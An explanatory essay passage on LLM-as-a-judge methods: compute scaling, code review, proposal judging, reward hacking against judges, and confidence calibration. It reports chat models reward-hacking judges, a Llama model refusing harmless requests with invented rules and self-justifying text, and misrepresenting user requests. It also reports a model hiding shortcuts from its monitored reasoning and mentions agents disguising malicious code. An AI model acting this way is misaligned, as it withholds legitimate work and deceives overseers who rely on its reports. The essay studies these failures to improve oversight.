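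DeepSeek found that giving its judge more runs could improve results more than training a larger judge. Repetition alone, going from one evaluation to 32, raised the 27-billion-parameter version's average accuracy across the benchmarks by only about one percentage point. The total gain was nearly three points when a second model discarded the less reliable half of the evaluations. This would be expected if many of the judge's errors were shared between runs. When most runs make the same error, a vote can't remove it, but a filter can sometimes keep the runs that avoided it.

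DeepSeek later used a similar second check in DeepSeekMath-V2, a system for mathematical proofs that it released in November 2025. One model looks for faults in a proof, and another checks whether the reported faults are real. Without the second check, a judge rewarded for finding faults can learn to invent them.

### Choosing among many answers

Developers also use judges to choose among k answers from the overseen model. The judge scores each answer, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The extra inference compute goes into producing the answers, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how well the judge scores them.

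Suppose one answer in a hundred is wrong but the judge rates it above any correct answer. A batch of 10 candidates has about a 10% chance of containing such an answer, and a batch of 200 has an 87% chance. Past some point, adding candidates mostly gives the judge more opportunities to choose a wrong one.

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) analyzes this mathematically in a simplified model. Choosing by score helps when the covariance between an answer's score and its true loss, meaning how bad it really is, is negative, so that answers with higher scores tend to be better. But if bad answers also tend to have scores unusually far from the average, in either direction, a strong preference for the top score will tend to select the judge's errors. There can then be a finite best number of candidates, k, beyond which adding more makes the result worse.

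One remedy is to rely less on the judge by picking an answer at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be picked, instead of always taking the top one. A temperature setting controls how strongly the scores count. For an imperfect judge, Halder and Pehlevan found that the best temperature was between the extremes of always taking the top answer and ignoring the scores. They saw the same general pattern when Mistral-7B judged Llama-3-8B's answers to school mathematics problems. Both models are small and old, but the argument about selection applies to any judge with systematic errors.

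Even an almost perfect judge gains slowly from more candidates. Halder and Pehlevan found that the remaining error fell as a power of k, the number of candidates, with an exponent of 0.187 for Llama-3-8B and 0.063 for a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. Doubling the number of candidates therefore removes about 12% of the remaining error for Llama and 4% for DeepSeek. The model that produces the answers sets this limit, because a judge can't choose a good answer that isn't in the batch.

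### Tools and running code

More reasoning and more votes work on the information the judge already has, while tools can give it new information. If a programmer changes how a function works, the changed lines may look correct even though another file still relies on the old behaviour. A judge that sees only those lines has to guess about the other file, however long it reasons. Search tools let it open that file, and running the code lets it check whether the program fails.

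Most earlier automatic reviewers saw only the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This was fast, but they couldn't see how a change affected the rest of the program. Trębacz and colleagues had people assess reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. GPT-5, shown only the changed lines, found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. Access to the project and the ability to run code helped, and training specifically for code review helped further.

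The false alarms arise because a reviewer that can't see whether a value has already been checked elsewhere must either warn about it or risk missing a real problem. The model received both the project files and the ability to run code, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each contributed. Reading files takes less compute and is safer than running code. Unfamiliar code may do damage, so the judge needs an isolated copy of the system to run it in.

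In the disk-space case, the judge could similarly be allowed to look inside "old_exports" and search for another copy of the accounts. That might settle the question without interrupting the programmer, but it would also expose the judge to any text in the files, including planted instructions. Anthropic's judge avoids this risk by not reading the output of earlier commands.

### A reviewer with a smaller budget than the author

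To write a correct change to a program, a model may have to read many files, try several approaches and run the tests after each one. A reviewer only needs to find something wrong with the finished change. Trębacz and colleagues therefore expected a reviewer to need fewer tokens than the model that wrote the change, and tested this by varying the reviewer's token budget.

One study measured how many known problems in OpenAI's own code GPT-5.1-Codex found at different token budgets. An earlier reviewing model had pointed out these problems, and people had confirmed them. Even with a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code, GPT-5.1-Codex found a large share of the serious problems. A larger budget mostly reduced false alarms and improved calibration, meaning its stated confidence was a better guide to whether it was right.

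The test can measure recall only on known bugs. Suppose some code contains 100 serious bugs, of which the earlier model found 60. With a small amount of compute, the new reviewer finds 54 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40. With a large amount, it finds 57 of the 60 and 23 of the other 40. Measured recall would rise only from 90% to 95%, making the extra compute seem hardly worthwhile, while true recall would rise from 58% to 80%.

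Bugs that one model has found are likely to be easier than average for a similar model to find again. If the reviewer uses its extra time to report something new, a person has to check whether it is a real bug or a false alarm. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A fairer test would include bugs that people had planted or that had come to light only after the code was in use, so that the list did not depend on what an earlier reviewer could find.

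As the budget shrank, recall fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. One possible reason is that Codex leaves fewer obvious bugs, so the remaining ones take more work to find. Another is that the reviewer and the author are the same model. If the code misses a special case because of a wrong assumption about a library, a quick review by the same model may repeat that assumption, and correcting it may take longer reasoning or running the code. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but testing another company's reviewer on the same code with the same budgets would help.

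OpenAI also tracks the reviewer's comments in everyday use. The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex in its cloud service, and 46% of those comments lead the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer is similarly effective on its own model's work, but note that the two groups of changes aren't fully comparable.

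These percentages are a weak test for shared errors because they cover only the comments the reviewer made, and a bug that both author and reviewer overlook produces no comment. A reviewer could miss half the serious bugs in Codex's code and still have 46% of its comments acted on. The faster drop in recall is more worrying because recall does account for bugs the reviewer missed.

The budget experiment counts against a general rule that a judge needs more inference compute than the model it checks. For ordinary bugs, a reviewer can catch many serious ones with much less. There is still a case for using more, since fewer false alarms would interrupt the programmer less often, and better calibration should help the judge escalate the right cases. OpenAI considered reducing bad comments important enough to accept slightly lower recall.

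Finding an accidental bug is usually easier than writing the program, but an agent that deliberately disguises its code can make the search as hard as its abilities allow. In the Backdoor Code game described earlier, more capable Guards did only slightly better against hidden malicious behaviour. OpenAI's experiment doesn't show how large a budget a judge would need against such an agent, or whether any budget would be enough.

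### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well models judge research ideas by asking them to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Unlike a program, which a reviewer can run, a research proposal can't be quickly checked to see whether it was a good idea. If developers want AI systems to do more AI safety research, they will need judges that can tell promising projects from poor ones.

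Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that existing tests don't cover. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four working on each question. They scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched those of their colleagues only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only the 92 pairs where one researcher remained strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time.

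The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experienced researcher's choice of project 60% of the time. Others scored as low as 41%, and almost all were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best models at the time on general tests of agents.

More inference compute helped Fable 5. When it saw two proposals side by side, it scored 48% at its lowest reasoning effort and 60% at its highest. Its score rose from 46% to 58% when it had to score each proposal separately. None of the other models that Baig and colleagues tested at several effort levels improved in both set-ups. The extra reasoning seems to have helped only a model that already had some ability at the task.

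Some of the remaining errors were systematic. Judges were instructed not to put much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, but the models still did. This consideration seemed to drive 42% of the models' written justifications when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions were different. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

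On the 74 pairs with different questions, Fable 5 reached 69%. If that figure and its overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the same-question pairs. When a judge is wrong that often, most of its runs will usually give the wrong answer, as in the example of the misread scripts, so taking a majority over more runs would lower its accuracy. The improvement that used the least compute here was to give the judge less to read.

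Reversing the order of the proposals also changed the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Baig and colleagues averaged the results over both orders, which is a sensible use of a second verdict because the two runs err in opposite directions. Models that were more sensitive to order still tended to score lower after averaging, so the sensitivity probably reflects a weak grasp of the proposals as well as a preference for one position.

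Written criteria were more useful than examples for some models. Fable 5 scored 46% with no guidance and 60% with the researchers' scoring guide. For Opus 5, adding examples of researchers' preferences to the guide lowered accuracy from 51% to 41%. The justifications suggest this happened because models given examples often looked for techniques that a particular researcher seemed to like, and learned little about what made a proposal good.

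A commenter on the *TASTE* post on the forum LessWrong objected that the models had too few tokens, and no web search, to form a considered opinion. Even at high effort, they used only a few thousand tokens on average. The criticism is fair if *TASTE* is taken as a measure of what a well-equipped judge could do. With web search and many more tokens, a judge could look up earlier work, check whether someone had already tried the idea, and perhaps run a small pilot experiment. *TASTE* measures how well models choose after a short period of reading and thinking. It scores their choices against researchers' preferences because nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded.

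With so few pairs, a model's score can be off by about ten points in either direction, so small differences between models mean little. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with human researchers. But a developer who had picked Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge because of its results as an agent would have done little better than chance on this task.

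## What happens when a model is trained against a reasoning judge

A developer can measure a judge's accuracy on a few hundred answers, but the result applies only to similar answers. Training changes the answers, because the model being trained produces more of whatever the judge scores highly, including anything the judge scores highly by mistake.

Suppose a judge overrates one kind of answer and is right about all the others. If one answer in a thousand is of that kind, a test of 700 answers has about an even chance of containing none, so the judge may well get a perfect score. Now suppose each round of training doubles the odds that the model gives such an answer. After ten rounds about half its answers are of that kind, and after fifteen 97% are, so the same judge is now wrong about almost every answer the model gives.

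The doubling rate is invented, and real rates depend on the model, the judge and the training algorithm. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, so developers could eventually replace such guesses with measurements.

Even a small mistake by the judge can distort training. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the model makes several attempts at each request. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. Suppose a judge gives seven attempts a 6 and overrates the eighth. The eighth attempt's adjusted score is about 2.6 whether the judge gives it a 9 or a 6.2. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which dilutes a small bias, but a slight error that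 is always in the same direction can still have a large effect over thousands of requests.

### Small judges taught by a larger one

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges by training models against them. They used general chatbot requests, whose answers no program can check. To tell whether a model had really improved, they used a larger model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge and treated its scores as correct by definition.

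The experiment had four steps:

1. The gold-standard judge reasoned at length about a large collection of answers and scored each from 0 to 9, which produced about 164,000 training examples.
2. Liu and colleagues trained smaller Qwen3 models to give the same scores. Non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned to output the score directly. Reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 8 billion, learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well, and then practised with reinforcement learning.
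3. Three chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters trained for up to 1,200 steps, each on the scores of one small judge.
4. The gold-standard judge scored the chat models' answers to 1,000 new requests at different points in training.

In the second step, a reasoning judge received a reward of 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, where s was the gold-standard score and ŝ was the judge's score. An error of three points received 0.89, while an unreadable score received −1. Most of the improvement from this training came from the judge producing fewer unreadable scores.

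The chat models never trained on the gold-standard judge's scores. If a small judge's scores rose while the gold-standard scores fell, the chat model was exploiting a weakness in the small judge.

This happened with every non-reasoning judge. Most chat models eventually got the top score of 9 from the judge they trained against, while their gold-standard scores rose and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop and allowed a higher peak, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent it. The standard penalty for moving too far from the original model didn't prevent it either.

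With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold-standard scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, reduced the reward hacking but did not prevent it.

Liu and colleagues had also tested the judges in the usual way, on 738 fixed examples. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

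| Small judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Result of training chat models against it |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Reward hacking |
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, reasoning, without imitating the gold-standard judge | 86.0 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning of about 40 tokens | 79.9 | Reward hacking |
| 8B, imitated reasoning of about 200 tokens | 86.0 | Less reward hacking, better gold-standard scores |
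| 8B, imitated reasoning of about 980 tokens | 89.3 | Very high gold-standard scores |
| 4B, imitated reasoning at the same high effort | 85.9 | Very high gold-standard scores |

A developer choosing by the fixed test would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with written criteria over the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, but only the smaller judge led to high gold-standard scores. The gold-standard judge wrote the criteria separately for each request. They raised agreement on the fixed test from 41.7 to 60.9 before the judge had any special training, but they didn't stop the reward hacking.

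The results so far support giving the judge more inference compute. Among the 8-billion-parameter judges that imitated the gold-standard judge, more reasoning led to better gold-standard scores. Judging took considerable compute, because a reasoning judge has to process every attempt the chat model makes. Liu and colleagues ran these judges on 32 graphics processors, as many as they used for the training itself.

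### High scores for useless answers

Liu and colleagues read the answers that had received high gold-standard scores and found that the chat models had learned to mislead the judge. One Llama-3.1-8B model refused harmless requests, such as writing a short essay about good habits. It justified the refusals with made-up rules and added text assuring the judge that refusing was correct. It did this consistently across the 100 examples they inspected.

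Training against either kind of judge therefore led to reward hacking. The gold-standard judge could recognise the tricks that models learned from the non-reasoning judges, but it failed to recognise the ones they learned from the reasoning judges, even though it had about fifteen times as many parameters as the Llama model and reasoned at high effort about each answer. Liu and colleagues reproduce one judgement in which it accepts the invented rule, finds no adversarial content and gives the answer a 9. A judge that escalates only when it is unsure would probably not have sent that answer to a person.

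The gold-standard judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulative answers, because Liu and colleagues had seen some in early experiments. They then added rules aimed at this pattern and changed the format of the instructions several times, but the judge still failed to detect it.

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard is a public test in which one model, here GPT-4.1, compares answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2% and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. On the test's hard prompts, the Llama model scored only 39.1%.

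Another Llama model did better on the hard prompts after training against a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs. It scored 86.2%, close to o3's 86.8%, and 90.8% on creative writing. It had learned to misrepresent what the user had asked for in ways that favoured its own answer, and GPT-4.1 tended to accept these claims. Comparisons can reduce random error, as Christiano suggested, but they did not remove this systematic weakness. They also used much more compute, because scoring eight attempts separately takes eight judgments while comparing every pair takes 28, and training took roughly six times as long.

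Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning, since judges trained without it led to ordinary reward hacking. Imitating that reasoning may have helped the small judges understand quality better. It may instead have given them the large judge's weaknesses, so that whatever fooled the small judge also fooled the large one. The answers themselves make the second explanation hard to dismiss. The success against GPT-4.1 suggests that these weaknesses aren't unique to gpt-oss-120b, but both are OpenAI models, and models from the same company tend to share errors.

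All the models in this experiment are now old. A current judge might detect such a crude refusal, but a current overseen model could also find subtler tricks. The experiment is strong evidence that a judge can reward worthless answers even when it is much larger than the model it checks and reasons for longer than a quick verdict requires. It is weaker evidence about judges that learn during training, because every judge in the experiment stayed fixed while the chat models changed.

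### Judges that fall behind

A fixed judge can also become less accurate when nobody is trying to mislead it. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a judge trained on weaker models' answers evaluates those of stronger models. Its main tests used competition-style mathematics problems with known solutions, so they didn't need a gold-standard model to decide which verdicts were right.

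Singh and colleagues divided nine models into two groups. The weaker models solved 17% to 26% of the problems on a single try, and the stronger ones 42% to 50%. They trained three models as judges, using three training methods for each. The judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one.

All nine judges trained on weaker models' answers did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Retraining from scratch on the stronger models' answers helped in every case. The next table shows the results for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the judge to prefer a correct verdict and explanation over an incorrect one.

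| Judge | Change when it moves to stronger models' answers | Gain from retraining on those answers | Remaining gap if the old judge is updated instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −5.5 points | +7.0 points | 3.3 points |
| Ministral-8B | −1.6 points | +4.3 points | 0.0 points |
| Mistral-24B | −3.2 points | +4.4 points | 0.7 points |

The sum of the first two columns compares each retrained judge on stronger models' answers with the original judge on weaker models' answers. All three sums are positive, between 1.2 and 2.7 points. With this training method, then, the original judges did worse on the stronger models' answers because those answers were unfamiliar, not because they were inherently harder to judge.

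Singh and colleagues tested judges on new answers to questions from their training and on answers to questions they had never seen. The judges were less accurate on the unseen questions in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest judge, Mistral-24B, lost the most accuracy, up to 10.2 points. It may have learned more about the particular training questions and relied on that knowledge when judging.

The models in this study had no contact with the judge, whereas training against a judge moves a model towards the judge's mistakes. A loss of a few points could therefore matter more than it seems to if the judge's errors all favour the same kind of answer.

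The obvious response is to update the judge during training, using the overseen model's latest answers. For two of the three models, updating an existing judge achieved most or all of what retraining from scratch did, which is encouraging (see the last column of the table). Retrained judges also stayed fairly accurate on the older answers. Across the nine combinations, they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on those answers.

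But updating the judge requires correct verdicts on the new answers, which are hard to get when a request has no ground truth. If Liu and colleagues had asked gpt-oss-120b to label the Llama model's refusals, many would have received high scores, and the updated judge would have learned to reward refusals more reliably. Getting better verdicts only where the judge is unsure would save money but miss the refusals it confidently approves.

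Liu and colleagues recommend training judges on deliberately misleading answers, updating their instructions and criteria, and combining several judges. McAleer's proposed game between a generator and a grader would continuously train the grader on misleading answers, but it also requires ground truth.

### Training on written reasoning

The misleading text in Liu and colleagues' experiment was in the answers. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and that reasoning may give a judge information that the action alone doesn't. OpenAI researchers report in *CoT Monitoring* (2025) that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking by a more advanced reasoning model when it could read that model's reasoning, and much better than a monitor that saw only the actions and outputs. Some of the reasoning contained explicit plans to subvert the task.

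That openness can disappear if the reasoning affects the score. To estimate how much is lost, Google put together an analysis of a small training run that had put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning and wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the measurements from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61% during training, while features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

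These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks. If the 26% increase refers to the number of shortcuts the model took, a model that took 100 at the start would have taken 126 at the end.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these assumptions, the number of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its shortcuts could have caught at most 89% of them at the start and 64% at the end. A developer who tracked only the hacking-related terms would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half while it was growing.

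A comparison that Cheng quotes from the same report makes it more likely that the pressure on the model's reasoning caused it to mention shortcuts less. In a similar run in which Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This was one small run, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a larger model. Cheng also points out that Gemini models are unusually good at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which might make them quicker to learn such omissions.

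### What to show the judge and what to score

Google's figures are a reason for developers not to let a model's written reasoning affect its training score. In the disk-space case, the agent might write that "old_exports" could be the only copy of the accounts and then delete it anyway. A low score for the deletion gives the agent a reason to keep the folder. If the judge lowers the score because of what the agent wrote, the agent can avoid the lower score by leaving out that sentence and still deleting the folder.

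A developer can avoid this by using two judges, in line with Shah and colleagues' advice on monitors. The first judge sets the training score and reads the agent's actions and their results, but not its reasoning. The second also reads the reasoning and alerts the developer, but its verdicts never affect the score.

A developer can easily break the separation by accident. If the developer discards every attempt that the second judge flags, the agent learns only from attempts that passed, which favours shortcuts the agent doesn't mention, much as a penalty would. Repeatedly adjusting the training until the alerts stop could have a similar effect, although more slowly. Even without these mistakes, training on the agent's actions also changes its reasoning somewhat, because the same parameters produce both.

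Christiano wanted the overseer to know what the agent knows. Withholding the agent's reasoning from the training judge makes this harder, because the reasoning is one of the few places where the agent's knowledge appears in words. The judge can recover some of that knowledge by examining the results directly. For example, it could search for another copy of the accounts without reading what the agent believed about them.

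None of this would have stopped the Llama model's refusals, since a judge has to read the answer it is scoring. Removing the model's self-praise might have helped, but the invented rules were part of the refusal. Liu and colleagues found the problem by reading a sample of the answers. A developer could do the same at intervals during training, and should include top-scoring answers as well as those that were difficult for the judge.

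## How a judge's uncertainty is measured

Escalation helps only if the judge is less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones, so a developer needs to measure its confidence. The usual measure is a number that the developer compares with a threshold. In the disk-space case, if the judge returned "allow" at 60% confidence and the threshold were 90%, the software would refer the command to the programmer before running it.

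### Calibration and the Brier score

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the verdicts it gives at 80% confidence are right. Researchers usually measure calibration error by grouping verdicts by confidence, then averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over individual verdicts, where p is the judge's confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90% confidence, a right verdict scores 0.01 and a wrong one 0.81. Exaggerating confidence makes the expected score worse. A judge with a 70% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if it reports 70%, and 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25 if it reports 90%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains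 that scores with this property combine calibration with informativeness, which is how well the confidence numbers separate one kind of case from another.

Escalation depends mostly on how informative the judge's uncertainty is. Suppose three judges each check 100 commands and get 70 right, and a person has time to review 50 of each judge's verdicts.

| Judge | Confidence and results | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC | Errors among the 50 least confident verdicts |
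|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on all 100 (70 right) | 0 | 0.210 | 0.50 | 15 on average |
| B | 90% on 50 (45 right), 50% on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.170 | 0.74 | 25 |
| C | 99% on 50 (45 right), 80% on 50 (25 right) | 19.5 points | 0.219 | 0.74 | 25 |

AUROC measures how well a judge's confidence ranks its right verdicts above its wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

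Judge A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is no better than chance for choosing which 50 cases a person should review. Judge C is badly overconfident and has the worst Brier score, yet 25 of its 30 errors are in the half of the cases where it is less confident. A developer who chose A over C because A has the better Brier score would leave ten more errors uncorrected, even with a perfect reviewer.

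### Recalibrating on labelled cases

A developer who knows the right verdicts for some past cases can correct C's numbers by replacing 99% with 90% and 80% with 50%. Isotonic regression does this for any number of confidence levels. It replaces each level with the judge's accuracy at that level, on the assumption that accuracy should never fall as confidence rises. Where accuracy does fall, the method merges the neighbouring levels and gives them their combined accuracy. If a judge was right on 60 of 100 verdicts at 80% and on 50 of 100 at 85%, both levels become 55%. Temperature scaling is simpler and uses a single number to push all the confidences towards or away from 50%.

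Recalibration turns C into B, but it can't help A, which gives every verdict the same confidence score. Afrin and Shihab (2026) point out in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that a correction that keeps the cases in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged. A developer who always escalates the least confident tenth of cases therefore gains nothing from such a correction. Recalibration matters when the threshold has to represent an actual probability, such as a 90% chance that the verdict is right.

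A correction may also fail on a new kind of task. Afrin and Shihab tested 13 judges, most of them small, on eight kinds of task. A correction fitted on one task and applied to another did harm in 34% of cases, while temperature scaling fitted on 16 labelled examples from the new task did harm in 9%. A correction fitted on a small sample can still do harm, though. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) fitted a separate temperature for each of three benchmarks. On new cases from those benchmarks, this improved the judge's probabilities on one and worsened them on the other two, where they had fitted the temperatures on 64 and 32 pairs of answers.

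### Verdict probabilities

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a judge that answers "allow" has also computed a probability for "block". Reading that number takes no extra computation. Li and colleagues studied TypeSafe's JEV, a commercial judge built around such probabilities, which returns a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. Across 4,850 judgments, JEV was right 55% of the time when its confidence was below 60%, and 98% of the time when its confidence was 100%.

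The probability a judge assigns to its verdict is less useful if the judge reasons first. The reasoning has usually decided the verdict by then, so the probability mostly shows how well the verdict follows from it. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) measured this in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. When GPT-4o chose between two answers, the standard deviation of its verdict probabilities averaged 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 when it explained itself first, which left almost nothing to distinguish close decisions from easy ones. A judge that gives a one-token verdict before reasoning, as Anthropic's does for Claude Code, would avoid the problem at that first stage.

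Developers who use another company's model may not be able to see these probabilities. Hsiao (2026) notes in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* that Anthropic has never provided them for Claude, and that Google stopped providing them starting with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Stated confidence

Any judge can state its confidence, in words or as a percentage, using only a few tokens. These answers tend to be coarse, and a threshold can't separate cases that share the same value. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found that Qwen3-32B used only eight different values on a standard classification test, and that more than half of its answers were exactly 95%.

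Stated confidence has also tended to be too high. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 judges on JudgeBench, a set of hard response pairs in which one response is correct and the other subtly wrong. GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 39 points. The error was 45 points for its verdict probabilities and 47 for the level of agreement among ten runs.

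Newer models respond better to instructions about confidence. Hsiao told judges that they had been overconfident and asked them to argue for both possible verdicts before choosing. When the task was to check whether a text was faithful to its source, these instructions cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Newer models kept their accuracy, while older ones became less accurate. On recent GPT models, stated confidence also held up better than token probabilities as the tasks became more subjective. This may not settle which signal is better, because *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that such comparisons depend on how researchers measure each signal. For example, an answer's token probability changes with the text before it.

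Training a model to state its confidence can reproduce judge A's problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in seven tries out of ten, and training teaches it to say 70% every time. The model is calibrated, but it is as confident in its three wrong answers as in its seven right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes training toward a weighted average of the success rate and whether the particular answer was right. With equal weights, the target would be 85% for each right answer and 35% for each wrong one, which still averages 70% over the ten tries.

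### Repeating or varying the question

Running the judge several times and counting how often it gives the same verdict shows how much the verdict depends on chance. Ten runs take ten times the compute and, as in the example of the misread scripts, can all make the same mistake. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) found that, on tasks with objectively correct answers, agreement among ten runs was worse calibrated than stated confidence for five of its six main judges.

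Changing the question slightly may reveal more than repeating it. When Li and colleagues sent JEV the same request again, none of 96 verdicts changed, but four of 48 did when they paraphrased the instructions. GPT-6 reversed its verdict on only 23 of 1,850 pairs when the two answers were swapped, and none of those 23 first verdicts had a confidence of 90% or above. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 52% of the reversals occurred at that level, so the second run revealed a weakness that its stated confidence did not. Averaging its probabilities over both orders raised its AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91.

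Developers with access to a judge's internals can also train linear probes, simple formulas that predict from the judge's internal activity whether its verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues found that probes took about a tenth of the compute of repeated runs. For the same six judges, the probes' calibration errors ranged from 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.07 to 0.21 for stated confidence. On an easier benchmark, the probes were too cautious and did worse than stated confidence for all six judges, which would interrupt the programmer unnecessarily.

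### Other judges and simulated annotators

A second, different model can catch errors specific to the first, but this requires another full judgment and fails when both make the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three language models to judge the items where JEV was most confident but wrong. The models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the errors were independent. Higher reasoning effort and more expensive models didn't change this pattern. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that a confident verdict is right, although disagreement still shows that at least one judge is wrong.

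In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) use a single model to imitate a panel of people. They show the judge a few examples of one person's preferences and ask it to judge the new case, then do the same for each of the other people. The judge's confidence is the average probability it gives the winning verdict across these prompts, so confidence is low when the simulated annotators disagree. The main version uses five prompts with five examples each, so each judgment takes five longer calls, and the developer has to collect the examples from people.

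Jung and colleagues tested this on chatbot answers and on summaries, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge. As a control, they ran it with random labels on the examples.

| Signal | Calibration error, chat | AUROC, chat | Calibration error, summaries | AUROC, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
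| Five prompts, majority's labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, individuals' labels | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

Random labels produced most of the improvement in calibration, so much of the benefit seems to come from averaging over varied prompts rather than from imitating people. Real preferences still helped, especially in ranking the verdicts on summaries, where random labels barely improved on the plain verdict probability. All five prompts go to the same model, though, so its blind spots can affect every answer. Jung and colleagues use this confidence estimate to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people, which requires more labelled cases.

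### Doubt about facts and doubt about wishes

In the disk-space case, a judge with more compute may be able to determine whether another copy of "old_exports" exists by searching for one, but it may still be unable to determine whether "free up some disk space" was meant to include old accounts. Suppose 60 out of 100 programmers who typed that request would want the folder deleted. If the judge has no other information about this programmer, its confidence in "allow" should be 60%, however long it reasons. A judge that reasons its way to 95% has become worse calibrated and will no longer refer the question to the programmer, who knows the answer.

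A judge can also be unsure because people disagree about the answer, and some questions divide people more than others. In one of the datasets Hsiao used, experts rated summaries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.80 on whether a summary was faithful to its source but only 0.40 on whether it covered what was relevant. Simulated annotators partly detect such disagreement. When Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions per case, an average of 90% of people sided with the majority on cases the judges had decided, and 82% on cases the judges had declined. The difference is modest, so people largely agreed on many of the declined cases, and the judges' doubts about those cases must have had other causes.

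A single confidence number doesn't show whether a judge is unsure because it lacks a fact or because the verdict depends on what someone wants. A developer could have the judge name a fact that would change its verdict, then let it look for that fact before interrupting anyone. If there is no such fact, the question should go to the person whose wishes are at stake.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

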